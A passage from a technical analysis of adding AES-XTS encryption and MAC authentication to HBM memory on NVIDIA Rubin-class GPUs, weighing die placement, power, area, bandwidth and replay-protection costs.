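The memory controller and the encryption can be on different dies. The controller needs the address of each request, but it can store ciphertext as easily as plaintext, and error correction works on either. NVIDIA could therefore keep the AES engines on the GPU die and send ciphertext to a controller in the base die, which would protect data both on the interposer and in the DRAM. The engines would occupy 4 to 16 mm² of the GPU die, while NVIDIA says NVHBM frees up to 30% more of that die for computing or other features.

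A custom base die would be more useful for an authenticated link, with engines and message counters at both ends. NVIDIA designs both the controller and the connection, so memory makers would not have to agree on a standard first. The number of engines would double, to about 1,200 for a GPU with Rubin's bandwidth, and the link would have to carry MACs as well as data.

Half of those engines would add heat underneath the DRAM. Spread over eight stacks, 23 to 46 watts is 3 to 6 watts per stack. NVIDIA expects a 15% power saving, which would be about 11 watts on a 75-watt stack, so the engines would use up a quarter to a half of it. The engines would also be larger and less efficient if the base die used an older process than the GPU. NVIDIA presents NVHBM as a way to increase bandwidth and save area and power, and doesn't mention encryption.

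### What could put a designer off

For AES-XTS alone, the added latency is too small to determine whether encrypting HBM is worthwhile. The added area is too, unless the engines need every optional protection. Power is more of a concern. Under NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use. If encryption drew 23 to 46 watts per GPU continuously, the same site could power 370 to 740 fewer GPUs. That is a real loss for the operator, though customers who want confidential computing may well pay a little more for it.

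A GPU that could bypass encryption would use almost no extra power outside confidential mode. Synopsys's core can pass data through without encrypting it, and Intel's TME has a similar setting for ordinary data. Every buyer would still pay for the extra silicon, and the GPU maker would still pay to design and test several hundred engines on the chip's busiest path.

MACs in ordinary memory are harder to justify because they reduce capacity and bandwidth, the two figures on which these GPUs are sold. With one MAC per line, the MI455X's bandwidth advantage over Rubin would grow from 21% to 29%. Still, NVIDIA's October revision cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by 2.8 TB/s for other reasons, more than twice what these MACs would take. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that the revision also lowered NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per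 GPU. If the GPU stored MACs only in confidential mode, the advertised figures would not have to change.

Replay protection carries the greatest risk for a designer because its overhead depends on the program. A customer whose software reads scattered data could lose most of the bandwidth. The designs that limit this loss need caches, predictors and trees in every channel, and so far they exist only in simulation, whereas AES-XTS engines are already on sale.
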